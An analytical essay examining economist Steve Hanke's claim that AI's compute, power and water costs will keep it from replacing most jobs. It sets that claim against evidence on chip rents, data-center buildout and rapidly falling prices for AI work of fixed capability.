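# Steve Hanke's claim that AI costs too much to replace most jobs

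## What Steve Hanke said, and the terms needed to judge it

The economist Steve Hanke says artificial intelligence (AI) will not take most people's jobs, because it uses up costly resources every time someone runs it. He told the news site Business Insider this in July 2026, and other outlets reported it on 3 August. He is mostly talking about large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and can then write letters, answer questions, produce computer code or work through longer jobs with little help. Forecasts of mass unemployment usually start from how capable these programs have become, but Hanke and the economist Craig Pirrong start from what they cost to run. That makes the dispute about whether a program or a person can do a given piece of work more cheaply.

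Hanke is a professor of applied economics at Johns Hopkins University, where he co-directs an institute for applied economics, according to the notes to unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 645* (2026). In the early 1980s he worked on President Ronald Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers. He is best known for his work on currencies. Big Think, an online magazine that interviewed him, credits him with predicting the falls of the French franc in 1993 and the Russian ruble in 1998, and he advised Albania's government on currency reform. His background is in money rather than computing or labor markets, but his argument is short enough to check without relying on his credentials.

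### What he told Business Insider

TechSpot reported Hanke's remarks on 3 August in *Economist Steve Hanke says AI won't destroy most jobs* (2026). The Chinese-language technology news site IT之家 reported them the same day in *经济学家汉克：AI成本极高，难以大规模取代人力* (2026), roughly "Economist Hanke: AI is extremely costly and will struggle to replace people on a large scale". IT之家 adds that he gave the interview by email, so the English quotations are presumably what he typed.

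The reports quote only one sentence from Hanke about jobs: "Businesses will not be firing everybody and replacing them with AI." They only paraphrase his reason. TechSpot writes, without qualification, that replacing everybody would cost companies more than hiring humans, while IT之家 writes that using AI costs more than employing staff "in many cases". Neither outlet gives a figure from Hanke for this comparison or names a job he applied it to.

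The difference between those two paraphrases matters because if AI costs more than staff in many cases, it may well cost less in many others, and a company could replace people in those. The flat version doesn't allow for such cases. Both outlets drew on the same interview, so their agreement makes it likely that Hanke gave cost as his reason in some form, but it doesn't show how strongly he put it.

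Hanke used his harshest language about a different belief, that AI will end up free to use and cost almost nothing to run. The best-known version is Elon Musk's forecast of an age of abundance in which money stops mattering. Hanke told Business Insider that this belief rests on "a disconnect from reality" and "a good dose of idiotic economic reasoning". He said AI is "incredibly costly" and needs "huge amounts of water, power, and physical capital", and he called some of its promoters "charlatans and hucksters". In all of these remarks, he was comparing the cost of AI with zero, not with a wage.

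He also objected that likening AI to software is "apples and oranges", which is the most useful point in the interview. In IT之家's fuller version, a company can copy and sell its software without limit at almost no cost, whereas AI needs more computing power and other resources each time it serves a user. TechSpot reports this as a point about customers, who in most cases face no additional costs once the software exists. The Chinese version is better economics, because plenty of customers pay for software every month, and software is distinctive in that one more copy costs the seller next to nothing. Hanke concludes that the limit on the AI revolution will be the "cost of scarce resources that are gobbled up by AI".

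Alongside Hanke's remarks, IT之家 reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta expect capital investments of about $700 billion in 2026 and about $1 trillion in 2027, as they build data centers for AI. These totals don't prove that AI costs more than people, because nobody can work out the cost of one piece of work from them without also knowing how many pieces of work the data centers will do.

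### His other remarks on AI

Hanke had been skeptical of AI for some time, though his doubts were mainly about share prices. According to IT之家, he warned in autumn 2025 that the boom could cool quickly if the big technology companies missed their growth targets, and told investors to buckle up. That December he told Business Insider, in answers he reprinted in his newsletter, *The Hanke Bulletin*, that his indicator of stock market bubbles was at an all-time high, but that nobody could know when the bubble would end, or whether it would pop or slowly deflate. In February 2026 he called AI overhyped and possibly dangerous. The warnings about shares have little bearing on jobs, because a company's shares can be far overpriced even if its product costs less than employing a clerk.

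The interview with Big Think matters more here because it contains his one number on the subject. The magazine asked him whether AI would replace most jobs, with the state paying everyone a basic income out of taxes on capital. He said no, because AI is "overhyped and oversold" and will probably replace "5% of repetitive and clerical work". He did not say where the 5% came from. This forecast is much bolder than the one he gave Business Insider, which would hold even if a company dismissed nine workers in ten, since that is not "firing everybody". It also seems to rest on what AI can do rather than what it costs. Someone who calls a product oversold usually means that it does less than its sellers promise, and if AI is only good enough to do a twentieth of this work, its price hardly matters for the rest. Hanke may well believe both that AI can do little and that it costs a lot, but the August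 reports contain only the argument about cost.

He seems to have written little about AI since. Fortune's index of his columns, *Steve H. Hanke*, lists thirteen between 4 August and 17 November 2026, on subjects such as the national debt, the Federal Reserve and Venezuela's currency. None has AI in its title.

### What one piece of AI work costs

A hypothetical furniture shop receives 12,000 complaint letters a year and wants an AI to draft the replies. The figures that follow are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

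Before the shop can use a model, a developer has to train it by feeding it text until it can write usefully. The shop can then have the model read a letter and draft a reply. Running a trained model in this way is called *inference*. Training and inference both take *compute*, the computing power that AI models run on, which comes mostly from specialized chips in data centers. Hanke's list of water, power and physical capital is a fair description of what compute requires. Van de Graaf (2025), in the International Monetary Fund's magazine *Finance & Development*, describes servers that draw electricity, cooling systems that consume water, and chips that depend on fragile supply chains. The largest data centers need tens of megawatts, as much as a small city, and companies are planning far larger ones.

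The developer charges the shop by the *token*, a small piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Both the text that goes into the model and the text that comes out count. Say that a letter, the shop's rules on refunds and the finished reply come to 4,000 tokens, at $5 per million. Inference for one reply then costs the shop 2 cents. (That is the developer's price. What the developer itself spends on running the model may be more or less.)

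A *fixed cost* does not change with the amount produced. Training is a fixed cost for the developer, who spends the same on it whether the model drafts one reply or a billion. The $6,000 the shop pays a programmer to connect the model to its records is also a fixed cost. *Marginal cost* is the cost of producing one more unit, here of having the AI answer one more letter. In Hanke's contrast, software and AI both have high fixed costs, but software's marginal cost is close to zero, while AI's stays above zero because every reply needs inference.

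Inference is only one of the things the shop pays for, though. Somebody has to read the drafts and rewrite the bad ones, and now and then a mistake will get through. The *full cost per task* is inference plus set-up, checking, correction and the cost of failures, for one task done to an acceptable standard. With an employee who costs $30 an hour, it might look like this:

| Item | How it arises | Cost per reply |
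|---|---|---|
| Inference | 4,000 tokens at $5 per million | $0.02 |
| Set-up | $6,000 spread over 12,000 letters | $0.50 |
| Checking | One minute of the employee's time | $0.50 |
| Correction | One draft in ten needs a six-minute rewrite, at $3 | $0.30 |
| Failures | One reply in 200 contains an error that the employee would not have made, and costs the shop $40 | $0.20 |
| Full cost per task | | $1.52 |

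An employee who writes the reply alone takes six minutes, which costs $3. The AI is therefore cheaper, and the price of compute makes very little difference. If tokens were free, the full cost would fall by 2 cents. If they cost fifty times as much, it would rise to $2.50, still less than the employee. But if the shop had only 1,200 letters a year, set-up would cost $5 a reply and the full cost would be $6.02. The employee would then be cheaper, even though the AI would use no more electricity per letter.

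By contrast, an AI that spends hours on a hard programming problem may use millions of tokens. At the same invented price, 2 million tokens would cost $10. Inference can easily be the largest cost of such work, and Hanke's point about resources is much stronger there.

### Four claims in one

The claim in the August headlines is really four claims, each resting on the one before:

1. AI will never be nearly free.
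2. It now costs more than people do, for most work.
3. It will go on costing more.
4. Therefore most jobs will survive.

Hanke's quoted words on cost directly support only the claim that AI will never be nearly free. The comparison with people and the "therefore" come from the reporters' paraphrase. "Most jobs" is TechSpot's phrase, but it seems a fair reading of him, since it falls between "not everybody" and the near-total survival of jobs that his 5% implies. It helps to consider the four claims separately, because any of them can be true while the next is false.

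The price of AI can stay well above zero and still undercut people. In the furniture shop, once the shop has paid for the set-up, one more AI reply costs $1.02, while an employee's reply costs $3. Washing machines also need water, power and physical capital, but very few households have gone back to paying a laundress for that reason. So even if Hanke is right in everything he says about resources, and right that Musk is dreaming, AI could still cost less than employing people.

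Now suppose that AI really does cost more than people for most work today. That tells us about today. If it costs twice as much as a person and its cost halves every year while wages stay put, it draws level after one year and costs a quarter as much as the person after three. TechSpot notes that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has long argued that gains in efficiency will bring the cost of AI down. To answer him, Hanke needs a reason why it won't fall far enough, and scarcity is only half of one. What a task costs in resources is their price multiplied by the amount that the task uses:

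resource cost per task = price of the resource × quantity used per task

Scarcity raises the price of the resources AI uses, but better chips and models reduce how much of them each reply needs. If the price of electricity doubles while a reply comes to need a tenth as much of it, the electricity for that reply costs a fifth of what it did. Hanke may still be right that AI will cost too much to replace most jobs, but the scarcity of these resources isn't enough to show it.

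The last step of the argument, that jobs are safe if AI costs more than workers, is also not quite certain, because employers don't always choose the cheapest option. An AI can answer a letter within a minute at three in the morning, and a shop that loses customers through slow replies might pay more than $3 for that. If enough employers did the same, people would lose their jobs to AI that cost more than they did. People might also stay cheaper than AI only by accepting lower pay, so they would keep their jobs but earn less.

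Hanke could be entirely wrong about cost and still be right that most people will keep their jobs, because jobs can survive for reasons unrelated to what AI costs. For example, the law may require a human signature, or customers may insist on talking to a person.

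## The case that scarce resources keep AI expensive

Hanke's quoted remarks fill only a few lines, but the economist Craig Pirrong made the same case at greater length on 22 July 2026, in a short essay on Streetwise Professor, a blog where he writes mostly about commodity markets. In *Category Errors In the Analysis of the Economics of AI*, Pirrong (2026) argues that people expect AI to replace everybody because they have assumed, often without noticing, that it will cost nothing to run, and he thinks they have mistaken it for software.

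Pirrong's wording is very close to Hanke's. Pirrong calls the reasoning behind mass replacement "incomplete, not to say idiotic", while Hanke spoke of "idiotic economic reasoning". Pirrong writes that "Fire everybody" is not a discriminating choice, and Hanke said that businesses will not be firing everybody. Both list water, power and physical capital, and both criticize Elon Musk. Hanke gave his interview in the same month as Pirrong's post, and reports of the interview came out twelve days after the post. This doesn't show that either borrowed from the other, since two economists annoyed by the same forecasts could easily make the same points. But the post is probably a good guide to how Hanke would make his argument in full.

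Pirrong's post establishes that AI costs something, but it does not explain why people would stay worth hiring. He left for "a later post" his explanation of what is wrong with the idea that AI will make people worthless. That explanation does not seem to have appeared. His blog carried three more posts up to 16 August, on commodity futures, a failed hedge fund and an academic scandal.

According to the published argument, AI takes chips, power and water every time someone uses it, unlike software, which costs almost nothing to copy or use. Those inputs get more expensive as the industry buys more of them, so firms will have to ration AI and won't use it to replace everyone.

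### AI compared with software

The first two premises repeat Hanke's "apples and oranges" point, and they are basically right. Pirrong recalls when the marginal cost of a program was a floppy disk, and now it is a download, whereas every answer from an AI takes up time on a chip and uses electricity. So the fact that AI is a kind of software doesn't mean it will be free.

AI and software are less distinct than Pirrong suggests, though. Highgamma, a commenter on the post, pointed out that companies can pay for inference once to have AI write a program, which then runs at software's usual low cost. The furniture shop could have an AI read all 12,000 letters. Or the AI could write a program that answers the simplest half of them, and those letters would need no more inference, this year or next. Highgamma doubts that this approach generalizes, and it surely won't work for a long conversation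 with an angry customer. But plenty of office work is routine enough that someone could have automated it years ago if programmers had been cheaper. For that work, AI is mostly a fixed cost, which makes Pirrong's contrast with software much weaker.

### Why costs could rise as the industry grows

Understanding the third premise requires the idea of a *supply curve*, which shows how much of something sellers will offer at each price. It slopes upward if buyers can get more only by paying more. For example, a region might have a dam that can produce electricity for 3 cents a kilowatt-hour, a gas plant that can do so for 6 cents and an old oil plant that can do so for 20. While the dam can meet all the demand, power sells for 3 cents. If data centers arrive and the region needs the oil plant as well, the price rises to 20 cents for everyone, because the dam's owner has no reason to charge less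 than buyers will pay.

An *increasing-cost industry* is one whose growth pushes up the price of its inputs in this way, so that every firm in it pays more per unit. Pirrong thinks it "highly likely" that AI is such an industry, which would mean that the more work people give to AI, the more each piece of that work will cost.

The supply curve flattens as suppliers get more time to build. In the imaginary region, 20-cent power would tempt somebody to build a second gas plant, and once it opened the price would fall back to 6 cents. Pirrong (2026) accepts the general point in a companion post from the same morning, *The Answer to the Data Center Wars is "Get the Prices Right"*. He describes the supply of electricity as close to vertical in the short term, when nobody can add capacity at any price. In the long run, he says, it depends on technology, capital costs, the supply of natural gas,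 and policy. But new supply may be slow to arrive. One of his readers complained that it takes eight years to build, compared with one year for the demand.

His evidence for the short run comes from PJM, which manages the grid in the region where much of the largest data center growth has happened. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power producers to have capacity ready for a future year. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024/25 to $269.92 for 2025/26. For 2026/27 it hit a cap of $329.17 set by federal regulators, and might have gone higher without it.

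Some evidence on household bills points the other way. Fortune's Rogelberg (2026), in *Data centers were actually making electricity costs cheaper*, reported in July that data centers had been lowering power costs, though the size of the planned buildout now threatens that trend. The usual explanation is that a big new customer helps pay the grid's large fixed costs. Pirrong replies that this works only while the grid has spare capacity, and that costs will rise sharply once demand reaches the limit. He seems right, and the PJM auctions suggest that parts of the country have reached that limit.

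### The inputs in 2026

In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) calculates that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together put more than $400 billion into capital investment in 2025, up from about $97 billion five years earlier. He expects the total to pass $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. He estimates that a one-gigawatt data center campus costs about $41 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment. In his September draft, he estimates that the American buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or about 3.6% of the country's economic output each year. By his figures, the railroads took about 2.2% a year at their peak.

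Van Nieuwerburgh cut that total to nearly $9 trillion in an October revision, and the economist Shane Greenstein (2026), in *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast*, warns against treating either number as a prediction. Both are estimates of what the buildout would cost if firms completed a certain share of their planned projects. High prices, bottlenecks and local politics could all prevent that, and Greenstein finds it plausible that firms will build about half as much.

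Capital is also scarce. Paul Krugman argues that investment in data centers has so far come at the expense of other investment, as one would expect if capital were limited. In *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, Krugman (2026) adds that an $8.2 billion data center campus employs between 50 and 150 people once it is running, while the same money spent elsewhere in the economy would support more than 10,000 jobs. This may complicate Hanke's argument, because AI's high cost can itself threaten jobs by drawing money away from investments that would employ more people.

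The evidence on electricity is less clear. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks that reliable power, transmission capacity and suitable sites now matter as much to the growth of AI as better models and chips do. Many older data centers can't supply the power and cooling that AI needs without extensive rebuilding. But in *AI Electricity use*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) worked from OpenAI's accounts for 2025 and concluded that today's AI use needs little electricity. He thinks this will stay true even at high but plausible rates of growth. He gets enormous figures only when he assumes that AI companies sell enough to justify their share prices.

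Memory chips are the clearest example of scarcity. *Charts of the Week*, a newsletter from the venture capital firm a16z, reported that contract prices for DRAM, a computer's working memory, had more than tripled by March 2026. By July, Blockworks' *Friday Charts* put the increase at tenfold in a year.

The most direct measure of what compute costs is the rent on chips, which many companies hire by the hour. The usual benchmark is Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. Its rent fell through 2024 and much of 2025 as supply caught up with the first rush of demand, then began to rise. *GPU and Compute Economics*, a set of industry notes posted online, records one-year contracts going from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour in six months, around the start of 2026, even though Nvidia was already shipping better chips. By mid-October the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, and the median advertised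 rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). These sources measure slightly different things, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain, but rents did rise. Newer chips cost far more. In late November the B200 rented for $9.52 an hour and the B300 for $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

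The rent on the four-year-old H100 chip rose, though one would expect it to fall every year as the chip aged. This is the best single piece of evidence for Pirrong's third premise. It doesn't show that AI's output got more expensive, and a16z's *Charts of the Week* reported that token prices fell by almost half in the same months.

The long-run curve also may not be steep. The financial journalist 许超 (Xu Chao), in *史上最大投资潮*, roughly "The largest investment wave in history", reports Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that the cost of building a given amount of data center capacity is rising by about 4% a year. If general inflation runs at 3%, as in one of his scenarios, the real increase is about 1% a year, during what would be the largest building program in American history. Prices that triple in a few months suggest a shortage, and shortages usually end when manufacturers build more factories.

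### Water

Hanke and Pirrong both include water among the scarce resources AI needs, and it is the first thing many people think of when they think about AI. Andy Masley, a writer known for disputing that AI's water use is a serious problem, discussed it with Yascha Mounk (2026) in *Andy Masley on Why Data Centers Aren't the Real AI Problem*. Mounk described a version of the worry that resembles Hanke's argument, in which people's jobs are safe because the world will run out of water before AI can replace them. Masley thinks people come to believe this because they hear huge totals with nothing to compare them with. He estimates that a person would have to ask a chatbot thousands of questions a day to raise their water footprint by 1%.

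Masley concedes that most of AI's energy now goes to agents, programs that work through long jobs by themselves, and those are also the programs most likely to replace workers. Water per dollar is therefore a more useful measure than water per question. Jon Haubert (2026), in *EIR Finds AI Inference Uses 1.9 Gallons of Water per $25*, reports an estimate by the energy analysts at Enverus that includes the water used to generate the electricity. At that rate, a company that spent an employee's $30 hourly cost on inference instead would use about 2.3 gallons. If water costs a cent a gallon, that adds 2 cents to the bill. Peter Sinclair (2026), in *Put Down that Latte*, finds the numbers compelling but discloses that Enverus sells services to energy companies and data centers. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, water would still be a trivial part of AI's cost.

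Data centers' demand for water is a local problem. The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) estimates that American data centers directly consume 17 to 19 billion gallons a year and will consume 60 to 110 billion by 2030. Two-thirds of the construction since 2022 has been in places already short of water. National averages don't show the strain on a town with one reservoir, and towns can reject new data centers. In the first three months of 2026, local campaigns led to the cancellation of 20 projects worth $41 billion, and water was one of the common complaints.

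Pirrong admits that he knows little about the technical side, but he makes a good point about the economics. Water has hardly any real markets, so its price is almost certainly wrong. Officials who can't rely on price will tend either to ban data centers or to let companies build what they like. Water could therefore slow AI by making permission to build harder to get, even though the water itself is cheap. That would keep chips scarce, which is a better argument for Hanke's side than the amount of water AI uses.

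### From a positive cost to a cost above wages

This leaves the fourth premise, that firms must ration AI. Pirrong expects them to decide carefully where and how much to use it. They will, as they do with anything that has a price. But a firm that rations AI will keep it where it saves the most money, which may mean using it to replace expensive employees. Pirrong is right that "fire everybody" is an undiscriminating choice, but a firm could choose carefully and still dismiss, say, forty clerks whose work AI can do for a third of the price.

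Pirrong argues that AI costs something, but he gives no numbers to show that it costs more than people. The H100 rents for $2.74 an hour. It draws about 700 watts at full load, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling. At an assumed 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity costs 14 cents an hour, or 5% of the rent. The other $2.60 mostly covers capital (the chip, the server, the building and the interest), along with the owner's staff and profit. As a rough check, 1.4 kilowatts of new data center costs about $57,000 at Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion per gigawatt. Spread over five years of constant use, that is $1.31 an hour before interest.

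Tripling the price of electricity would raise the cost of a chip-hour only to $3.02. The jump in PJM's capacity price, from $28.92 to $329.17, adds less than 2 cents per chip-hour. A power shortage matters mainly when a data center can't get connected at all.

The employee in the furniture shop costs $30 an hour, about eleven times as much as an H100. But an hour of chip time isn't equivalent to an hour of human work. One H100 running a small model can draft many letters in an hour, while a large model may need several chips at once and still fail at a job that a person would have finished. On inference alone, AI costs more than this employee only if it takes more than eleven chip-hours to do what the employee does in one hour. On the B300, at $10.85 an hour, the break-even point is a little under three chip-hours. Only measurements of real tasks can show whether AI needs more or less chip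 time than that.

Customers' bills also don't settle whether scarce resources keep AI expensive, and Pirrong's own earlier work weakens his argument here. In *From Punch Cards to Tokens*, a post of 2 July, he compares the way AI companies charge by the token to IBM's old practice of making its customers buy IBM punch cards. IBM priced the cards above what they cost to produce, so that heavy users would pay more. If AI companies do the same, part of every bill is a markup that a competitor can undercut, rather than the cost of a scarce resource.

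A better argument from scarcity, which Pirrong doesn't make, is that competition for chips could raise the cost of AI to the level of wages. Suppose that AI could do an hour of the $30 employee's work in a single chip-hour, which rents for $2.74. With too few chips to go round, employers would bid against each other until the rent came close to $30, since below that each of them would still save money. AI would then cost about as much as a person, however cheap it was to produce, and most people would keep their jobs because there weren't enough chips to replace them. This is probably the strongest argument on Hanke's side, and the rising rent of a four-year-old chip fits it well.

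The argument works only while chips stay scarce, and a $30 rent on something that costs a few dollars to supply would be a strong reason to build more. In Van Nieuwerburgh's September scenario, 183 gigawatts are completed in the United States by 2032. At 1.4 kilowatts each, that would power about 130 million H100s, or roughly 1.1 trillion chip-hours a year. Americans work about 300 billion hours a year, so there would be about four chip-hours for every hour of human work, or two if Greenstein is right and firms build half as much. Training would take some of those chip-hours, but most of the chips would also be much better than an H100. The shortage could protect most jobs well into the 2030s if an hour of human work takes ten chip-hours, but if it takes a tenth of one, even the smaller buildout would have enough chips to do all of that work twenty times over.

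## The case that AI will become cheap enough to replace most workers

Elon Musk, whom Hanke and Pirrong both criticize, expects AI and robots to produce so much that work becomes optional. On Peter Diamandis's podcast *Moonshots* in January 2026, he told people not to worry about saving for a retirement ten or twenty years away, because the money won't matter by then. He thinks everyone will have a "universal high income", enough to buy almost anything they want. But at an investment forum in November 2025, he said that electricity and physical matter would still be constraints after money stopped being relevant. It's hard to see why money would become irrelevant while electricity stayed scarce, so Hanke's argument is stronger on that point. However, Musk's prediction about jobs doesn't depend on money becoming irrelevant.

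Nvidia's Jensen Huang agrees only that costs will fall. In January 2026 the company said that its new Rubin chips would cut the cost of producing a token by up to 90% compared with its earlier Blackwell chips. Nvidia sells these chips, and the 90% figure is a maximum. But Huang doesn't expect mass unemployment, and in June 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything that Dario Amodei had been saying about AI.

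Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. He repeated the forecast about office jobs in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He said much more about what AI will be able to do than about what it will cost.

None of the three makes the whole argument, which goes as follows. AI will become able to do most jobs, and once it can do a job, the cost of using it for that job falls quickly. So within a few years AI is cheaper than the worker, and the employer switches. The evidence on prices is about the fall in cost and cannot show that AI will be able to do most jobs.

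### From nearly free to cheaper than a wage

Some earlier forecasts predicted that AI would do work for almost nothing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, wrote in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* that the price of many kinds of labor would fall toward zero. In 2024 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, said that within 15 or 20 years people would produce new knowledge at "almost zero marginal cost". Axios' *New AI hype alert* objected that the industry was spending hundreds of billions of dollars up front. That spending is a fixed cost, so it is a weak reply to a claim about marginal cost. Axios also made a good objection, which Hanke repeated two years later, that running the models still takes a lot of hardware and energy.

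By June 2025 Altman was making a more modest prediction, that the cost of intelligence would end up close to the cost of the electricity used to produce it. That would still make AI cheaper than the $30-an-hour employee. An H100 uses about 14 cents of electricity an hour, so even if AI needed a hundred chip-hours to do an hour of the employee's work, it would cost about $14.

### Why the same work gets cheaper

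*Price at constant capability* is the price of AI work of a given quality, compared over time. Several factors lower it at the same time.

According to *Trends in AI* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Performance per dollar rose almost not at all until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. This improvement is too slow by itself to do what Musk expects, and a shortage can cancel a year of it, as the rise in H100 rents did.

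Programmers also find ways to get more out of the same chips. In one technique, a small model predicts the next few words and a large model checks them all at once, which is faster than having the large model write them one by one. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the world's capacity to run AI agents at 4.6 times what it was a year earlier, while raw computing capacity was 2.6 times what it was. Each unit of compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

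The biggest savings probably come from smaller models. A developer can have a large, expensive model work through thousands of problems and then train a small one to imitate its answers, which is called *distillation*. The small model needs less compute per token. Epoch AI found that when a new level of performance first requires a data center, models that run on a home computer can match it within about a year. A limited supply of chips can also run more small models than large ones. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion for the number of AI agents that could soon be running on cheap models.

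*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly developers are reducing the compute needed to train a model of a given capability. It combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into one scale of capability. Its central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given point on that scale falls about sixfold a year. The rate is hard to measure, and the paper's range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

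That figure is for training, so it can't be compared directly with wages. But as a rough rule, the compute needed to run a model grows with the square root of the compute used to train it. Cutting training compute by a factor of six would then cut inference compute by a factor of about 2.4.

Finally, competition holds prices down. Some developers publish *open-weight* models, which anyone can run. Any firm with chips can sell these models' output, so nobody can charge much more for it than it costs to produce.

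### How fast the price has fallen

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) is probably the most careful measurement of price at constant capability. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price anyone charged at the time, taken from archived web pages. This gives the cost of the whole test, which accounts for some models needing many more tokens than others. The paper uses prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to estimate how fast the cost of a given score fell, counting only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

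The cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, and by a factor of 11.7 a year on competition mathematics. The overall estimate is a factor of five to ten a year. The uncertainty is large, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 11.5 for the science exam.

They also split the fall into its causes. For open-weight models alone, the cost of a given science score fell by a factor of 4.6. They attribute the gap between 4.6 and 5.3, a factor of about 1.15, to shrinking profit margins. Better chips account for a factor of about 1.4. They attribute the remaining factor of about 3.2 to better algorithms in a broad sense, including smaller models and better training data. In mathematics, the factor for algorithms is almost the same, at 3.3, but the one for margins is much bigger, at about 2.5. The split matters for the forecast because margins can only shrink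 so far, while there's no obvious limit to how much algorithms can improve.

The test closest to a job was SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix faults in real software. Prices for that test fell by an estimated factor of 4.7 a year, but the estimate is based on just 13 data points, and its interval of 0.7 to 32 is consistent with no fall at all. The evidence for rapid price declines is much better for exam questions than for work an employer would pay for.

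Epoch AI's own estimates are higher. In 2025 it found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score, and by a factor of 40 a year for matching GPT-4 on science questions. Those were prices per token, which understate the cost of using models that need many tokens. Its September 2026 report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), counts the full cost of reaching a score. It found that this cost had fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of about 13 a year, on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. The summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026), describes this as four times faster than the fall in the price of DNA sequencing.

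In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, reports this as a roughly 725-fold drop. This drop isn't typical. At a rate of 13-fold a year, the price would fall about 47-fold in 18 months. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a post on the company blog of CatalystNeuro, used a different set of data on cost per task and found a drop of about 30-fold in a year.

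The main evidence against Hanke's claim comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026). Zhu collected 21,024 list prices, estimated each model's capability from its benchmark scores, and calculated how the price of a given capability changed each month, much as statisticians do for computers. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the list price per token fell by about 40% a year (95% interval: 10% to 59%). All of that fall came in 2025, with none in the first seven months of 2026.

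Part of the difference is that Zhu covers everything on sale, while Epoch AI follows the cheapest model that is good enough. That can't explain all of it, because Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above a fairly high level of capability, and it fell by only 57% a year, a factor of 2.3. Zhu also measures price per token, so a model that reaches the same answer with a tenth of the tokens looks no cheaper. When Zhu tried to measure price per task, the data didn't establish any decline, but they covered only 14 of the 87 models in Epoch AI's comparison and, as Zhu says, can't test Epoch AI's result. For 56 models in 2025, Zhu could weight prices by how much people used each model, and the yearly factor rose to more than 20. Because reasonable choices of method move the estimate from 1.7 to more than 20, no single rate can be quoted with much confidence.

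Zhu's most useful finding for an employer is that the price of any particular model falls by only about 7% a year. Almost all of the saving goes to customers who switch to a newer model. A company that builds its complaints system around one model will therefore save little unless it switches, and it has to test the system again each time it does.

Prices also fall fairly slowly when measured by tier. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the token price of economy models halves every 1.1 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years, which are yearly factors of 1.9 and 1.6. The best-known forecast implies a similar pace. In March 2026 the research firm Gartner predicted that running a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, would cost AI companies over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. Rogelberg, in *'The cost of compute is far beyond the costs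 of the employee'*, cites this as a sign that AI could become economical. A 90% fall over five years is a factor of only 1.6 a year, but Gartner held the size of the model constant. If a model a tenth of the size can do the same work by 2030, the cost of that work will fall by much more than 90%.

In late 2026, buyers could save a lot of money by choosing a weaker model. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scores models on an index that combines many benchmarks. In November it gave Meta's Muse Wonder a score of 44 and Muse Ember a score of 36, but Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task. Ember was still far behind the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65. That gap may not matter for writing refund letters, but buyers can't yet get the same saving on work that only a model near the top can do.

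### How long until AI matches a wage

Suppose AI costs R times as much as a person for some task, and its cost falls by a factor of g every year while the wage stays put. After t years the ratio is R divided by g to the power t. Setting that equal to 1 gives:

years until AI matches the wage = ln(R) / ln(g)

If AI costs five times as much as a person and its cost falls tenfold each year, it will match the person's cost in ln 5 / ln 10, or about 0.7 years. If its cost only halves each year, this will take 2.3 years. The wait depends on the logarithm of the starting cost ratio, so a much higher ratio adds relatively little time. With a tenfold fall each year, even an AI that costs fifty times as much as a person would match the person's cost in 1.7 years.

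| Rate | What stays the same | Yearly factor | Wait if AI costs 5 times as much | Wait if AI costs 50 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Score on five benchmarks | 13 | 0.6 years | 1.5 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score on a science exam | 5.3 | 1.0 years | 2.3 years |
| Zhu | Capability, priced per token | 1.7 | 3.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Gartner | Size of the model | 1.6 | 3.5 years | 8.5 years |

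Falling prices seriously weaken any argument based on today's costs. Even at the slowest of these rates, AI that costs five times as much as a person today would cost less than that person before the middle of 2030. Hanke's argument can hold for decades only if the price stops falling or if AI now costs vastly more than a worker.

But the formula favors AI by assuming that the whole cost falls, when only the cost of inference does. For example, a task might cost $100 with a person and $500 with AI, of which $450 is inference and $50 is paying an employee to check the result. If inference costs fall by a factor of ten a year, AI takes about eleven months to match the person's cost, instead of the eight the formula gives. If checking costs $110, AI never matches it, even with free inference. The formula also needs a starting ratio of AI cost to human cost. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models,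 points out in a review of such measures that the cost of reaching a given standard is finite only if the model can reach it.

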